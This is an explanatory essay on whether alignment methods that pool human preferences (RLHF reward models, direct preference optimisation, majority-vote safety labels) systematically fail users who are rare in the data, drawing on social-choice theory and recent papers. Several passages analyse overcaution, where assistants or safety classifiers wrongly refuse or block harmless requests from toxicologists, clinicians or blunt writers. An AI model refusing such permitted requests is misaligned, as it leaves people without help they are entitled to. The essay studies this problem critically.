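# Do alignment methods built on aggregate preferences systematically fail unusual users?

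## How assistants learn from pooled judgments, and what would count as systematic failure

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude learn how to answer partly from human raters, who read two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Developers pool these judgments and train the assistant to give the kinds of answers that raters tend to prefer. They also add separate software that looks for dangerous requests, and they tune it on typical traffic. Both practices rely on what most people say and want, so they may predictably fail unusual users. Unusual users are people whose needs, way of speaking or requests are rare in the data that developers used to train or test a system.

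A woman who loses track in long paragraphs and takes figures of speech literally might ask an assistant whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. The right answer for her is two plain sentences. If most raters prefer a longer answer, with a friendly opening and some background on both drugs, the assistant gives her that instead. Nobody at the company decided that it should, and she might get a short, plain answer by asking for one. To tell whether her case is bad luck or a fault in the method, we have to trace how the raters' choices affect the answer she gets.

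### From preference pairs to a finished assistant

Preference training starts with a language model that can already write fluent answers. Developers collect two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the one they prefer. The two answers and the rater's choice form a preference pair. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, writes that even well-resourced projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of these judgments, and contrasts a few thousand raters with billions of users.

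So developers fit a second model, the reward model, which learns from the pairs to score any answer, including those no rater saw. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that these scores have to generalize to new answers, new prompts, and people who were not raters. An unusual user may be far from the training data in all three respects.

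The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt, P is the probability that a rater picks A, r(A) and r(B) are the answers' scores, and exp is the exponential function. P is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises above B's. β sets how quickly P changes with the gap between the scores. When β is near zero, raters choose almost at random regardless of the scores, and when it is large they nearly always choose the higher-scoring answer. Only β times the gap matters, so one can set β to 1 and let the scale of the scores adjust to compensate. Halpern and colleagues leave β out of this formula and use the letter for something else. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

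Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer the long answer about ibuprofen to the short one. With β at 1, the best fit scores the long answer about 0.85 points higher, because that gap gives a P of 0.7.

The formula gives each answer a score, r, but has no symbol for the rater, so it implicitly assumes that everyone shares the same scores. If 70% of judgments favor the long answer, they could come from 100 similar people who each pick it seven times in ten, or from 70 people who always want the long answer and 30 who always want the short one. The fitted scores are the same in both cases. Halpern and colleagues write that the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of a common truth. They also note that the approach has worked well where raters largely agree. Researchers use the term "pooled reward" for a single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons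 as if one person had made them all.

The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A penalty keeps the assistant near its starting point, and developers choose how strongly the reward counts against this penalty. At the mathematical optimum, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e raised to the power of its score times this strength, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. If the assistant began by giving the long and short ibuprofen answers equally often, at a strength of 1 it gives the short one three times in ten, matching the raters' proportion. At a strength of 5, it gives the short one about once in seventy times. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and fits the assistant to the pairs directly,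 but its standard version uses the same formula and the same shared r.

The reward model scores each answer together with its prompt, so the scores can reflect needs that the user states. If the woman writes "two short sentences, no small talk", a rater comparing answers to that prompt would probably favour the short one, whatever his own preference. Gârbacea therefore goes too far in writing that pooled training treats all requests as equivalent regardless of context. Pooling does harm when the user has not stated a need, cannot easily state it, or has stated it in words that the raters or the model misinterpret. Even when stating the need works, having to do so every time is a burden that some users face and others don't.

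### Safety classifiers and account monitoring

Assistants also rely on components that preference training did not produce. A safety classifier, for example, is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Developers train it on examples labelled harmful or harmless and set a threshold for blocking. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more innocent users. The false positive rate measures this second error as the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags.

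A low average error rate can hide a very high rate for a small group. For example, a classifier might screen a million harmless requests, 2,000 of them from toxicologists. If it flags 20% of the toxicologists' requests, because they often mention poisons, and 0.1% of the rest, it raises about 1,400 false alarms, an overall rate of only 0.14%.

Account monitoring follows a user over a longer period, and the company may warn the user or restrict or close the account based on the pattern it finds. Even small error rates can then add up for the same people. If each of a toxicologist's questions had an independent one in five chance of being flagged, asking ten questions would carry about a 90% chance of at least one flag. Raters' preferences among answers did not cause this problem, and a better reward model alone would not fix it.

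### What written principles change

Developers now also write long documents about how their models should behave and use them in training. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, describe their text as crucial to how Anthropic trains its general-access models and as the final authority over the company's other guidance. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that Anthropic uses it directly in training, including to generate synthetic data and rank responses. A model applying the text presumably replaces the crowd of raters in producing these rankings, which yield preference pairs. The later training steps can stay much the same.

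OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target for training and evaluation, and says explicitly that it is not a training recipe. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company revised it in October 2026 because models need good judgment in situations that their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision removes most of the detailed guidance on style so that style can adapt to what people prefer, and adds guidance on using past conversations and memories to work out what someone wants. The woman with the tablets would benefit if the model learned her preferences. On her first visit, though, it has no history to draw on, so pooled preference would probably still determine the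 length and warmth of the answer.

Neither document gives a figure for how much today's assistants still depend on pooled human preferences. The most likely inference is that written principles now determine much of how assistants handle refusals, honesty and conflicting instructions, while pooled taste still shapes the tone, length and general feel of an answer. If so, a result from a reward model trained purely on human comparisons cannot be applied directly to Claude or ChatGPT as they stand.

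Writing the principles down doesn't remove the problem either. Halpern and colleagues argue that a constitution is itself the product of aggregating preferences, one level up, and that someone must still use discretion when its principles conflict. That is a fair point, but an unusual user can at least read a text and object to it, which she can't do with a score. Some of Anthropic's text is also written with such users in mind. Askell and colleagues use "always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a rule that would misfire in unusual cases, and they let users switch that default off where there are no signs of risk. Training is the harder limit. OpenAI concedes that real use contains a long tail of contexts and edge cases that no training process can fully cover, so a model may fail a rare user despite a principle meant to protect her, because it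 was never trained on anyone like her.

### Rare, disadvantaged and malicious are different things

Here, an unusual user is someone who is rare in the preference data. Discussions of this subject often conflate this with being rare in the world or being disadvantaged. The toxicologist is statistically rare but usually well placed in life. People who speak English as a second language are often disadvantaged and outnumber native speakers, but they can still be rare in the data because, as Gârbacea notes, preference datasets mostly represent English-speaking, Western, educated people. Disadvantage affects how much a failure matters and who has the means to get around it, but not whether a failure has occurred.

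Oddness is a poor sign of bad intent, because many malicious requests are written in ordinary prose and most odd requests are innocent. An assistant also can't see the motive behind a message. Askell and colleagues suggest imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the reply that works best as a policy for all of them. If the message asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined, the model should explain what not to mix, because most senders are curious or careful and the information is easy to find. For a sufficiently dangerous task, it should decline even if only one sender in a million would do harm with it.

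This is sensible, but the strict version of the policy also refuses the other 999,999 people, and those among them with a real need for the answer are likely to be specialists or people in odd circumstances. Askell and colleagues count excess caution as a risk just as real as harm. Still, a developer can knowingly accept false refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests, in order to stop a rare catastrophe. Whether that tradeoff is right is a separate question from whether the false refusals keep falling on some identifiable group.

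### Noise, threat, stereotype

An assistant can fail the woman with the tablets in three ways, and each tends to arise at a different point. In the first answer she got, her preference was treated as noise. The data may have included preferences like hers as scattered minority votes, which were averaged out when the score was fitted.

Now suppose she asks, in her usual blunt style, "How many of these tablets is dangerous?" She wants to avoid an accident, but someone planning to harm himself might type the same words. The assistant may refuse because of its training, or a classifier may block her message. In either case, the system detects that her message is unusual but wrongly treats her as a threat.

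Or the assistant notices her short sentences, guesses that she is a child, and leaves out the part about dosage. Critics of pooling ask assistants to adapt to the user, but this one has adapted to its idea of people who write as she does. More personalisation can make this failure by stereotype worse, so a remedy for the ibuprofen answer can lead to the dosage answer. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on the same danger from the October Model Spec, which says that a model optimising for immediate approval fails in the cases nobody fully anticipated, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism.

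### A test for "systematic"

Every assistant makes mistakes, so an anecdote about a badly served user is weak evidence of systematic failure. Here, a systematic failure is an error that predictably affects identifiable users, results from the method rather than chance, and persists when developers add more data of the same kind. Each case therefore has to be checked against all three criteria.

To show that an assistant systematically fails a group, we must be able to describe the group in advance, for example as speakers of a dialect, people who disclose a diagnosis, or members of a profession. If the group is just "the people whom the assistant misunderstood", the claim is true by definition.

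Long, warm answers might come from the pooled reward, from the text the model was first trained on, or from a product decision. Researchers with access to the system's components can separate these causes by comparing a model before and after preference training, running matched answers through a reward model, or switching off a classifier. Outsiders testing a commercial assistant usually see only the finished product, so they can establish that a group gets worse answers but must infer why. Many strong claims in this field rest on that inference.

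Collecting more data in the same way, from the same mix of people and with the same labels, can fix some failures but not others. If a reward model misjudges a way of speaking only because it saw fifty examples, a collection a hundred times larger would include about 5,000, and the error may shrink. Such scarcity is serious for the people affected while it lasts, but further collection can cure it. In the ibuprofen example, asking 10,000 raters instead of 100 makes the 70% estimate more precise, but the fitted score still ranks the long answer first for everyone who types that prompt. The blunt question about dangerous tablets is a worse case, because two people with opposite intentions can send identical words. A classifier can't learn to tell them apart, however many more messages are labelled from the words alone.

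## One reward model for people who disagree

In the ibuprofen example, 70% of raters preferred the long answer, so the short one lost. That is defensible if an assistant has to give everyone the same answer, unless the people in the minority have much more at stake. But pooled labels contain very little information about how much each person has at stake.

### A small group with a strong need

Suppose all users type the same prompt, and the assistant can reply with answer A or answer B. An answer's utility is its value to a user, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nine in ten users value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, so either answer is acceptable to them. The remaining one in ten value A at 0 and B at 1. The raters come from the same population, and each chooses between the answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using their own utilities and β = 5.

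| | Share | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1/(1 + e^−0.5) = 0.6225 |
| Minority | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1/(1 + e^5) = 0.0067 |
| Everyone | 1 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.561 |

The average utility of A is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54, and that of B is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, so B is slightly better for the population as a whole. Yet A wins 0.9 × 0.6225 + 0.1 × 0.0067, or about 56%, of the comparisons, and the best-fitting reward model scores A about 0.245 above B. If the starting model gave both answers equally often, training at a strength of 5 makes the assistant choose A 77% of the time, and training at a strength of 20 makes it choose A 99% of the time. With no penalty for departing from the starting model, the assistant always gives A, and a tenth of its users always get an answer that is useless to them.

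The loss happens in the curve that turns utilities into choices. The minority's utility gap between the answers is ten times the majority's, but a rater can't choose B more than 100% of the time. The minority's choices therefore sit only 49 points from an even split, about four times the majority's 12. Weighted by group size, A gains 11 points from the majority and B gains 5 from the minority. If choices had been strictly proportional to utility, A would have scored 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and B would have won with 0.1 × 1 = 0.10.

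Less decisive raters would have produced a better result. With β at 1, B wins narrowly, because the strength of a rater's preference affects a single choice only through how much the rater hesitates. More labels wouldn't help, just as they didn't in the ibuprofen example.

### Who gave which label

In a different population, everybody agrees that A is better than B by 0.049. With β at 5, these people also choose A 56% of the time. The two populations produce identical labels, as in the ibuprofen example, but the right answer is A for the united population and B for the divided one.

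Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, state the general result that nobody can learn the average reward across types of user from labels that don't show which rater gave them. Halpern and colleagues explain that the problem arises whenever the curve relating utility to choice isn't a straight line. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is or what standard they applied. They proposed estimating a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so that disagreement at least shows up. Even that would fail in the two-answer case, because the divided and united populations produce identical labels.

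Collecting two labels from each rater can help distinguish these populations, however. Suppose each rater judges the same pair twice and the two choices are independent. The choices match 51% of the time in the united population and 58% in the divided one, because the minority nearly always repeats its choice. Shirali and colleagues used paired labels from the same person to correct direct preference optimisation, though only approximately. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can, under fairly mild conditions, reveal the whole mix of types in the population. The pooled reward therefore fails here partly because of how developers record labels, which they could change.

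### Reward scores as a Borda count

With more than two answers, the pooled reward amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. In preference training, an answer's Borda score is its chance of beating a rival drawn at random from the answers that raters compared.

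Given unlimited comparisons and a freely adjustable score for every answer, the fitted rewards rank answers in the order of their Borda scores. In Halpern and colleagues' proof, fitting stops when each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the two orders must match. If nothing keeps the assistant near its starting point, both RLHF and direct preference optimisation then put all its probability on the Borda winner.

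Under Borda, the majority's first choice can lose. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Each colour scores a point every time someone ranks it above another colour, which gives red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins as a compromise that nobody ranked last, even though three of the five people ranked blue first.

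A reward model could also learn to favour a compromise that nobody strongly wants, even where other options would do more good in total. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, another third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average value to users of 1.33 on the paper's scale, while medium ones average 1. Medium summaries still rank first, because they beat each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons.

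The ranking also depends on which other answers are in the pool. Shirali and colleagues take two equally common types of user and three answers, and raise the third answer's share of the pool from 2% to 4%. Nobody's preferences change, and the third answer never ranks first, but the top-ranked answer changes from the second to the first. They found the same sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 people about buying electric cars. They chose that question to demonstrate the effect and estimated the utilities from the survey answers, so the result shows that the effect can occur with real opinions, but not how often it does. According to Halpern and colleagues, language models are particularly vulnerable to this effect because they produce many near-copies of one answer, and the number of copies can shift the other answers' scores.

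Real reward models also differ from Borda in that they can't adjust each answer's score freely, because the same parameters score every prompt. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and others that, under this constraint, a simple linear reward model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other. The model fits comparisons that matter little to the total error less accurately so that it can fit those that matter more. Questions that few people ask plausibly produce comparisons that matter little, though the proof shows only that such failures are possible, not that they are common.

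### How much utility can go missing

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average utility, and 2 means users may get only half of it on average. The two-answer example on its own gives a ratio of 0.55/0.54, or 1.02.

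Their worst case is a stretched version of it. Let about 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value the special answer at 0 and everything else at 0.1. With β at 5 and the minority at 19.9%, every comparison between any two answers becomes an even coin flip. The special answer has an average utility of 0.199 and the others 0.080, a ratio of about 2.5. But since all the labels are coin flips, a method can only find the special answer by luck, and with hundreds of answers that luck is rare. From this construction Gölz and colleagues proved that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

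(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

The limit is 2.53 when β is 5, and close to β/2 when β is large. They also suggest a realistic value for β. If people choose their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34.

| Method | Free to move any distance from the starting model | Held near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |
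| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| RLHF | at least about β, at most of order β² | exponential in β, or unlimited |

For RLHF without restraint, the upper limit is the square of the formula above, which is 6.4 when β is 5. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) lowers the limit to twice the formula, or about 5.1 at the same β, when each voter supplies a full ranking.

### Why staying near the starting model can make it worse

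The last entry in the table is the alarming one, and it comes from the KL constraint that developers add to stop the assistant drifting. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained assistant's mix of answers has moved from the starting model's. Always giving an answer that the starting model gave half the time results in a KL divergence of 0.69, while always giving one that it gave once in a million times results in 13.8. The constraint sets a fixed limit on this divergence, so the assistant can't take up some answers no matter how high they score.

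Gölz and colleagues built a case in which the budget rules out the answer that nearly everyone wants. In an example of such a case, with β at 5, there are three answers. 97% of users value *c* at 1, *a* at 0.2 and *b* at 0, while the other 3% value only *b*, at 1. Raters saw *c* 150 times as often as either alternative, but the starting model almost never writes it. The scores of *a* and *b* therefore depend almost entirely on how each does against *c*. Both nearly always lose, but *b* gets the higher score because it wins 3.6% of the time, helped by the 3% who value it, and *a* wins 3.2%. Since the budget rules out *c*, training moves the assistant to *b*, which has an average utility of 0.03, compared with 0.194 for *a*.

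This ratio can grow exponentially as β rises, and it has no limit if developers also choose the two answers in each pair in a correlated way. In this example, 3% of users got their way and 97% got nothing, so the result doesn't prove that RLHF overrides minorities.

A year later, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), which Haghtalab also co-wrote, made that result much less worrying. It traced the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compared and the answers that the starting model tends to write. When the two match, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards has a distortion of order β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. When they differ, the loss grows with the mismatch. The paper's plain-language summary concludes that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users differ. In practice, comparisons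 of answers sampled from the model being trained should therefore be fairly safe, and reused comparisons of other models' answers less so.

### Two proposed repairs

Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores. It sets up a game between two policies, which are rules for how often to give each answer. Each policy draws an answer, and the policy whose answer raters would prefer more often wins. The goal of training is a policy that no other policy within the same KL limit can beat more than half the time. If one available answer beats every other, the policy always gives it. If raters as a group prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, the policy mixes the three.

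Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning reaches the lowest possible distortion whatever the starting model, the budget or the choice of pairs. No policy wins more than half of its comparisons with the Nash policy on average, including the policy with the highest average utility. That policy's average utility can therefore exceed the Nash policy's only by the factor that the curve allows. In the case of *a*, *b* and *c*, Nash learning would compare *a* with *b* directly and avoid the disaster, because *a* wins 71% of the time.

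The Nash policy would not help the minority in the two-answer example, because A beats B in 56% of comparisons and the policy therefore gives A. In the example with five people and their colours, it gives blue, the majority's favourite, whereas Borda gave the compromise. A rule that better protects the average in the worst case can do less for people who are outnumbered. In practice the two rules may differ little. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) compares ways of selecting among a model's candidate answers, and on three datasets Borda selection won nearly as often as Nash selection. But win rates, like the labels, count choices and don't measure how strongly people need an answer.

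Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, kept the reward model and changed how it learns. They first showed that, under certain assumptions about the data, ordinary training produces a weighted average of the raters' utilities, where each rater's weight is the variance of their choices. Raters who waver therefore count the most, and a rater who is nearly certain every time counts for almost nothing, even if that certainty reflects a strong need.

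Ordinary training adjusts the scores until they reproduce how often each answer wins. The sign estimator instead minimises the number of comparisons in which the scores rank the two answers differently from the rater. When utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, each user who values an answer more than average is matched by another who values it less by the same amount. The answer that wins more than half its comparisons then also has the higher average utility, so the estimator recovers the right order. Aouad and colleagues tested it on simulated personas modelled on real people, without imposing symmetry. Disagreement with the population's average preferences fell from 12% under standard RLHF to 8% with the sign estimator.

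Symmetry is a reasonable assumption for many tastes but a poor one for unusual users. If nine people slightly prefer A and one desperately needs B, their preferences are highly asymmetric. A wins most comparisons, so Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator picks A. It would also fail on the example that opens their case against RLHF, in which 70% of users gain 1 from an option and 30% lose some larger amount. Standard training picks the option however large the loss becomes, and the sign estimator would too, because the option still wins 51% of the time.

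### Average welfare is not protection for minorities

Most of this theory measures how well a method serves users on average. In the two-answer example, B has the higher average utility only when more than 9.1% of users need it, but pooled comparisons favour B only when more than 19.9% do. Between those figures, pooling favours A even though B is better on average, and the minority suffers for it. Below 9.1%, A is better on average, so even a method with a perfect distortion of 1 would give A every time. A minority of 2% would then get nothing, and many unusual users are rarer than that.

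An alternative to maximizing the average is to maximize the welfare of the worst-off group, as a method called MaxMin-RLHF aims to do. Shirali and colleagues point out that people's choices reveal differences between answers, but not how well off each person is to begin with. They proved that, under weak conditions, only a weighted average of users' rewards ranks the answers the same way for every set of rewards that fits the data. Protecting the worst-off therefore requires some outside judgment of how badly off people are.

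Even the average depends on a judgment like that. The example assumes that one person's gain of 1 equals ten people's gains of 0.1, and that all raters share the same β. But a decisive rater gives the same labels as a desperate one. The theory also assumes away the question of whether a minority label reflects a need or a mistake.

Worst cases may also be rare. *Optimal Voting* (2026) reviews research showing that when voters' utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, Borda comes to maximise average welfare as the electorate grows. Simulations with other distributions mostly give similar results. This is decent evidence that a pooled reward serves the average user tolerably, but much weaker evidence about a small group with similar needs, because the independence assumption rules such groups out.

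Arrow's impossibility theorem is often cited in this debate, but it supports less than people think. Mishra (2023) applies it to RLHF in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*. The theorem shows that, with three or more options, one voter must dictate the result of any voting rule that always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options without regard to the others. But Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that Arrow was combining rankings, and that later work in social choice also covers utilities, grades and approvals. Noisy comparisons contain some information about how strong preferences are, as the case of β at 1 showed, and an assistant can vary its answers, while Arrow's rule must settle on one ranking. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026)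 calls such theorems "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for alignment.

The Borda count avoids having a dictator by giving up Arrow's condition that the ranking of two answers not depend on other options. Adding a few more copies of a third answer could therefore change the winner. This defect can hurt anybody, and Arrow's theorem doesn't imply that the losers will be unusual users.

### What distortion looks like with real ratings

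Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used the scores that 3,369 people gave to four coffees. They treated the scores as utilities, simulated one comparison per person, trained on those comparisons, and tested the result on the scores of people held out from training. For each of six overlapping groups, they divided the utility of the best fixed mix of coffees for that group by the utility the group received. The worst-served group's ratio averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under a method that was given each person's group memberships and could vary its choice of coffee accordingly.

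A ratio of 1.28 is a noticeable loss but far from the theoretical extremes. In the main experiment, the simulated raters always chose the coffee they had scored higher, which makes β infinite, so the theory gives no guarantee. More tellingly, learning one policy for everybody raised average utility compared with serving the coffees at random, but lowered it for several groups. Random serving had a worst-group ratio of only 1.12.

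Brodkey and colleagues ran a parallel test on AI answers, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and scored six replies to "Why is the sky blue?". The worst-group ratio under Nash learning was 1.36. In this test, random service did worse, at 1.74, partly because two of the six replies were false. The coffee figures deserve more weight because the personas' scores are only a model's predictions of how people would respond, though choosing coffee is very different from getting medical advice.

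Neither test measured RLHF itself. The coffee groups were also broad, defined by traits such as age, gender, expertise and having children. A group making up 0.1% of people, spread across these broad groups, could fare far worse without noticeably changing any of these ratios.

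## When raters disagree: noise or information

A reward model fitted to individual comparisons at least keeps the proportion of raters on each side, but safety labels often don't. Developers ask several people whether a text is harmful, take the majority's answer, and train a classifier on it as though everyone had agreed. Whether this wrongs the minority depends partly on whether they thought about their labels or clicked carelessly.

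### Two votes to one

HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 posts, each of which three crowdworkers labelled hateful, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that the raters disagreed on 950 of the test posts, about half. On 405 of those, they split two to one between hateful and offensive. Majority voting labels such a post as if all three raters had agreed, and the third rater's judgment drops out of the training data.

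Muhumuza and colleagues trained three versions of BERT, a small and fairly old language model. One learned from the majority labels and another from the proportions, so a two-to-one split became 0.67 and 0.33. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged the predictions. All three scored 80% or slightly more on the unanimous posts but only 55–58% on the split ones.

That gap alone doesn't show that anyone was wronged. The test counts only one answer per post as correct, presumably the majority's, so a model that had learned the minority's view would score badly. The confidence figures are more informative. When the model trained on majority labels got a hateful-or-offensive post wrong, it gave its answer an average probability of 0.71, although at most one of the three raters could have chosen that label. The average was 0.65 for the model trained on proportions and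 0.50 for the one with separate outputs. Majority labels don't record disagreement, so they give a model little information about when to be uncertain. A moderation system that sends only uncertain posts to a human would leave many of these errors unreviewed.

Separate outputs lowered confidence, but they also lowered accuracy on disputed posts labelled offensive, from 45% with majority labels to 25%. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the 106 outputs pools the raters again. They also treat any extension of their result to RLHF as a hypothesis, since they tested one dataset and one kind of model.

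HateXplain's raters also highlighted the words that justified their label, which allows a partial check on whether dissenting raters were simply mistaken. For each pair of raters who chose different labels, Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. The result was at least 0.5 for 58% of the pairs, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Raters who disagreed overlapped about as much as raters who agreed. This is evidence against the idea that dissenters hadn't read the post, and suggests that people draw the line between offence and hatred in different places.

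With three raters, a two-to-one split on a particular post could be one person misreading rather than a real difference of opinion, as Muhumuza and colleagues admit. Suppose everyone considers a type of post hateful but clicks the wrong label 15% of the time. Three raters will split on 38% of such posts. Three raters drawn at random will also split on 38% of them if nobody misclicks but 15% of people sincerely consider these posts merely offensive. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) estimates that it takes up to 20 raters per item to tell fairly reliably whether polarised ratings reflect differences between groups of raters.

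More raters help only if developers keep the share of raters who gave each answer, rather than just the majority answer. If 30% of people hold a minority view, that view wins a vote among three random raters 22% of the time, but among 21 raters it wins less than 3% of the time. Under majority voting, minority views therefore lose more often as raters are added, which meets one of the criteria for a systematic failure. HateXplain has no information about the raters' backgrounds, so it can't show whether the failure falls on an identifiable group or on different people for each post.

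Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested how reducing ratings to a majority vote affects language models. They trained seven models on toxicity ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. Training on five-point ratings reduced it about 22% more than training on two-way ratings, so finer detail in the labels seems to help too. But a less toxic model may not serve people who disagree with the majority any better.

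### Ratings with no preference behind them

Keeping every label makes sense only if the labels reflect real opinions, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that they form opinions on the spot based on what the wording brings to mind. In one preference dataset, a rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, a spread that can be explained without assuming the rater holds minority values.

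Ghafouri and colleagues take their main evidence on harm from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to much the same request worded differently. Most judgments were stable across three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent. The same person's two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases, but by more than 30 points in 17%.

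For their best-known result, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure, and it isn't a retest. They had three language models sort the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the assignments on which all three models agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores

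A ratio well below 1 means that the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. If the ratio is near 1, the theme makes no difference to how widely the scores vary, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts at different levels of harm. Two raters, each with an average variance of 1,000 on their random sets, might score the same five prompts about self-harm, ranging from a worried parent's question to a request for instructions. If one rater reacts to the topic and gives 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95, the variance is 10 and the ratio is 0.01. If the other reads closely and gives 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95, the variance is 1,170 and the ratio is 1.17, so the careful rater counts as inconsistent.

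The measure could therefore remove sincere raters, including unusual ones. The woman with the blood-pressure tablets might consider a blunt question about overdoses harmless and a coaxing one quite harmful. Her scores within the theme would then vary widely, for a reason she could explain. A rater who held the odd view that all questions about drugs are harmless would pass, because their scores would be uniform. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that filtering may discard valid signal, and that consistent scores don't show whether a rater is applying a private definition of harm.

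Li and colleagues report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but the counts in their appendix suggest a smaller effect. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called it harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 of the 150 labels, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11 labels, or 7%. Together these make 28 labels, or 18.7%, so the reported figure probably adds the two. If so, filtering out the inconsistent raters changed about one label in nine, on prompts chosen largely because they were borderline.

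The direction of the change matters more for unusual users. The steadier raters scored prompts 13 points higher for harm on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgment tends to be permissive, but the measure may produce some of this pattern, since a rater who gives low scores to the innocent prompts within a grim theme will have both a lower average and a higher ratio. Either way, a classifier trained on the filtered labels would probably block more borderline requests. For example, clinicians and researchers have good reasons to ask which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents, a prompt that divided Li and colleagues' raters.

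Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether inconsistency is related to raters' backgrounds. Among 97 raters, traits such as ethnicity, gender, age, education and politics predicted almost none of it. This is reassuring about those groups, but the traits did not include disability or dialect.

### Filtering out spam without filtering out dissent

Most filters are cruder than this ratio. They drop raters who disagree too often with everyone else. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common methods on two datasets in which separate quality checks had already identified the spammers. In one, 123 people judged the safety of conversations, and 19 of them were spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers answered a survey about their work, and 40 of them were spammers.

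On the safety data, two of the methods improved accuracy slightly when they removed only the worst-scoring 2–4% of raters, but accuracy declined when they removed more. On the survey, removing raters didn't help at any setting. Most spammers' answers looked like anyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, while honest raters varied more. A filter for unusual answers can therefore keep a spammer who always clicks the most common answer and remove a sincere dissenter. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters with such methods.

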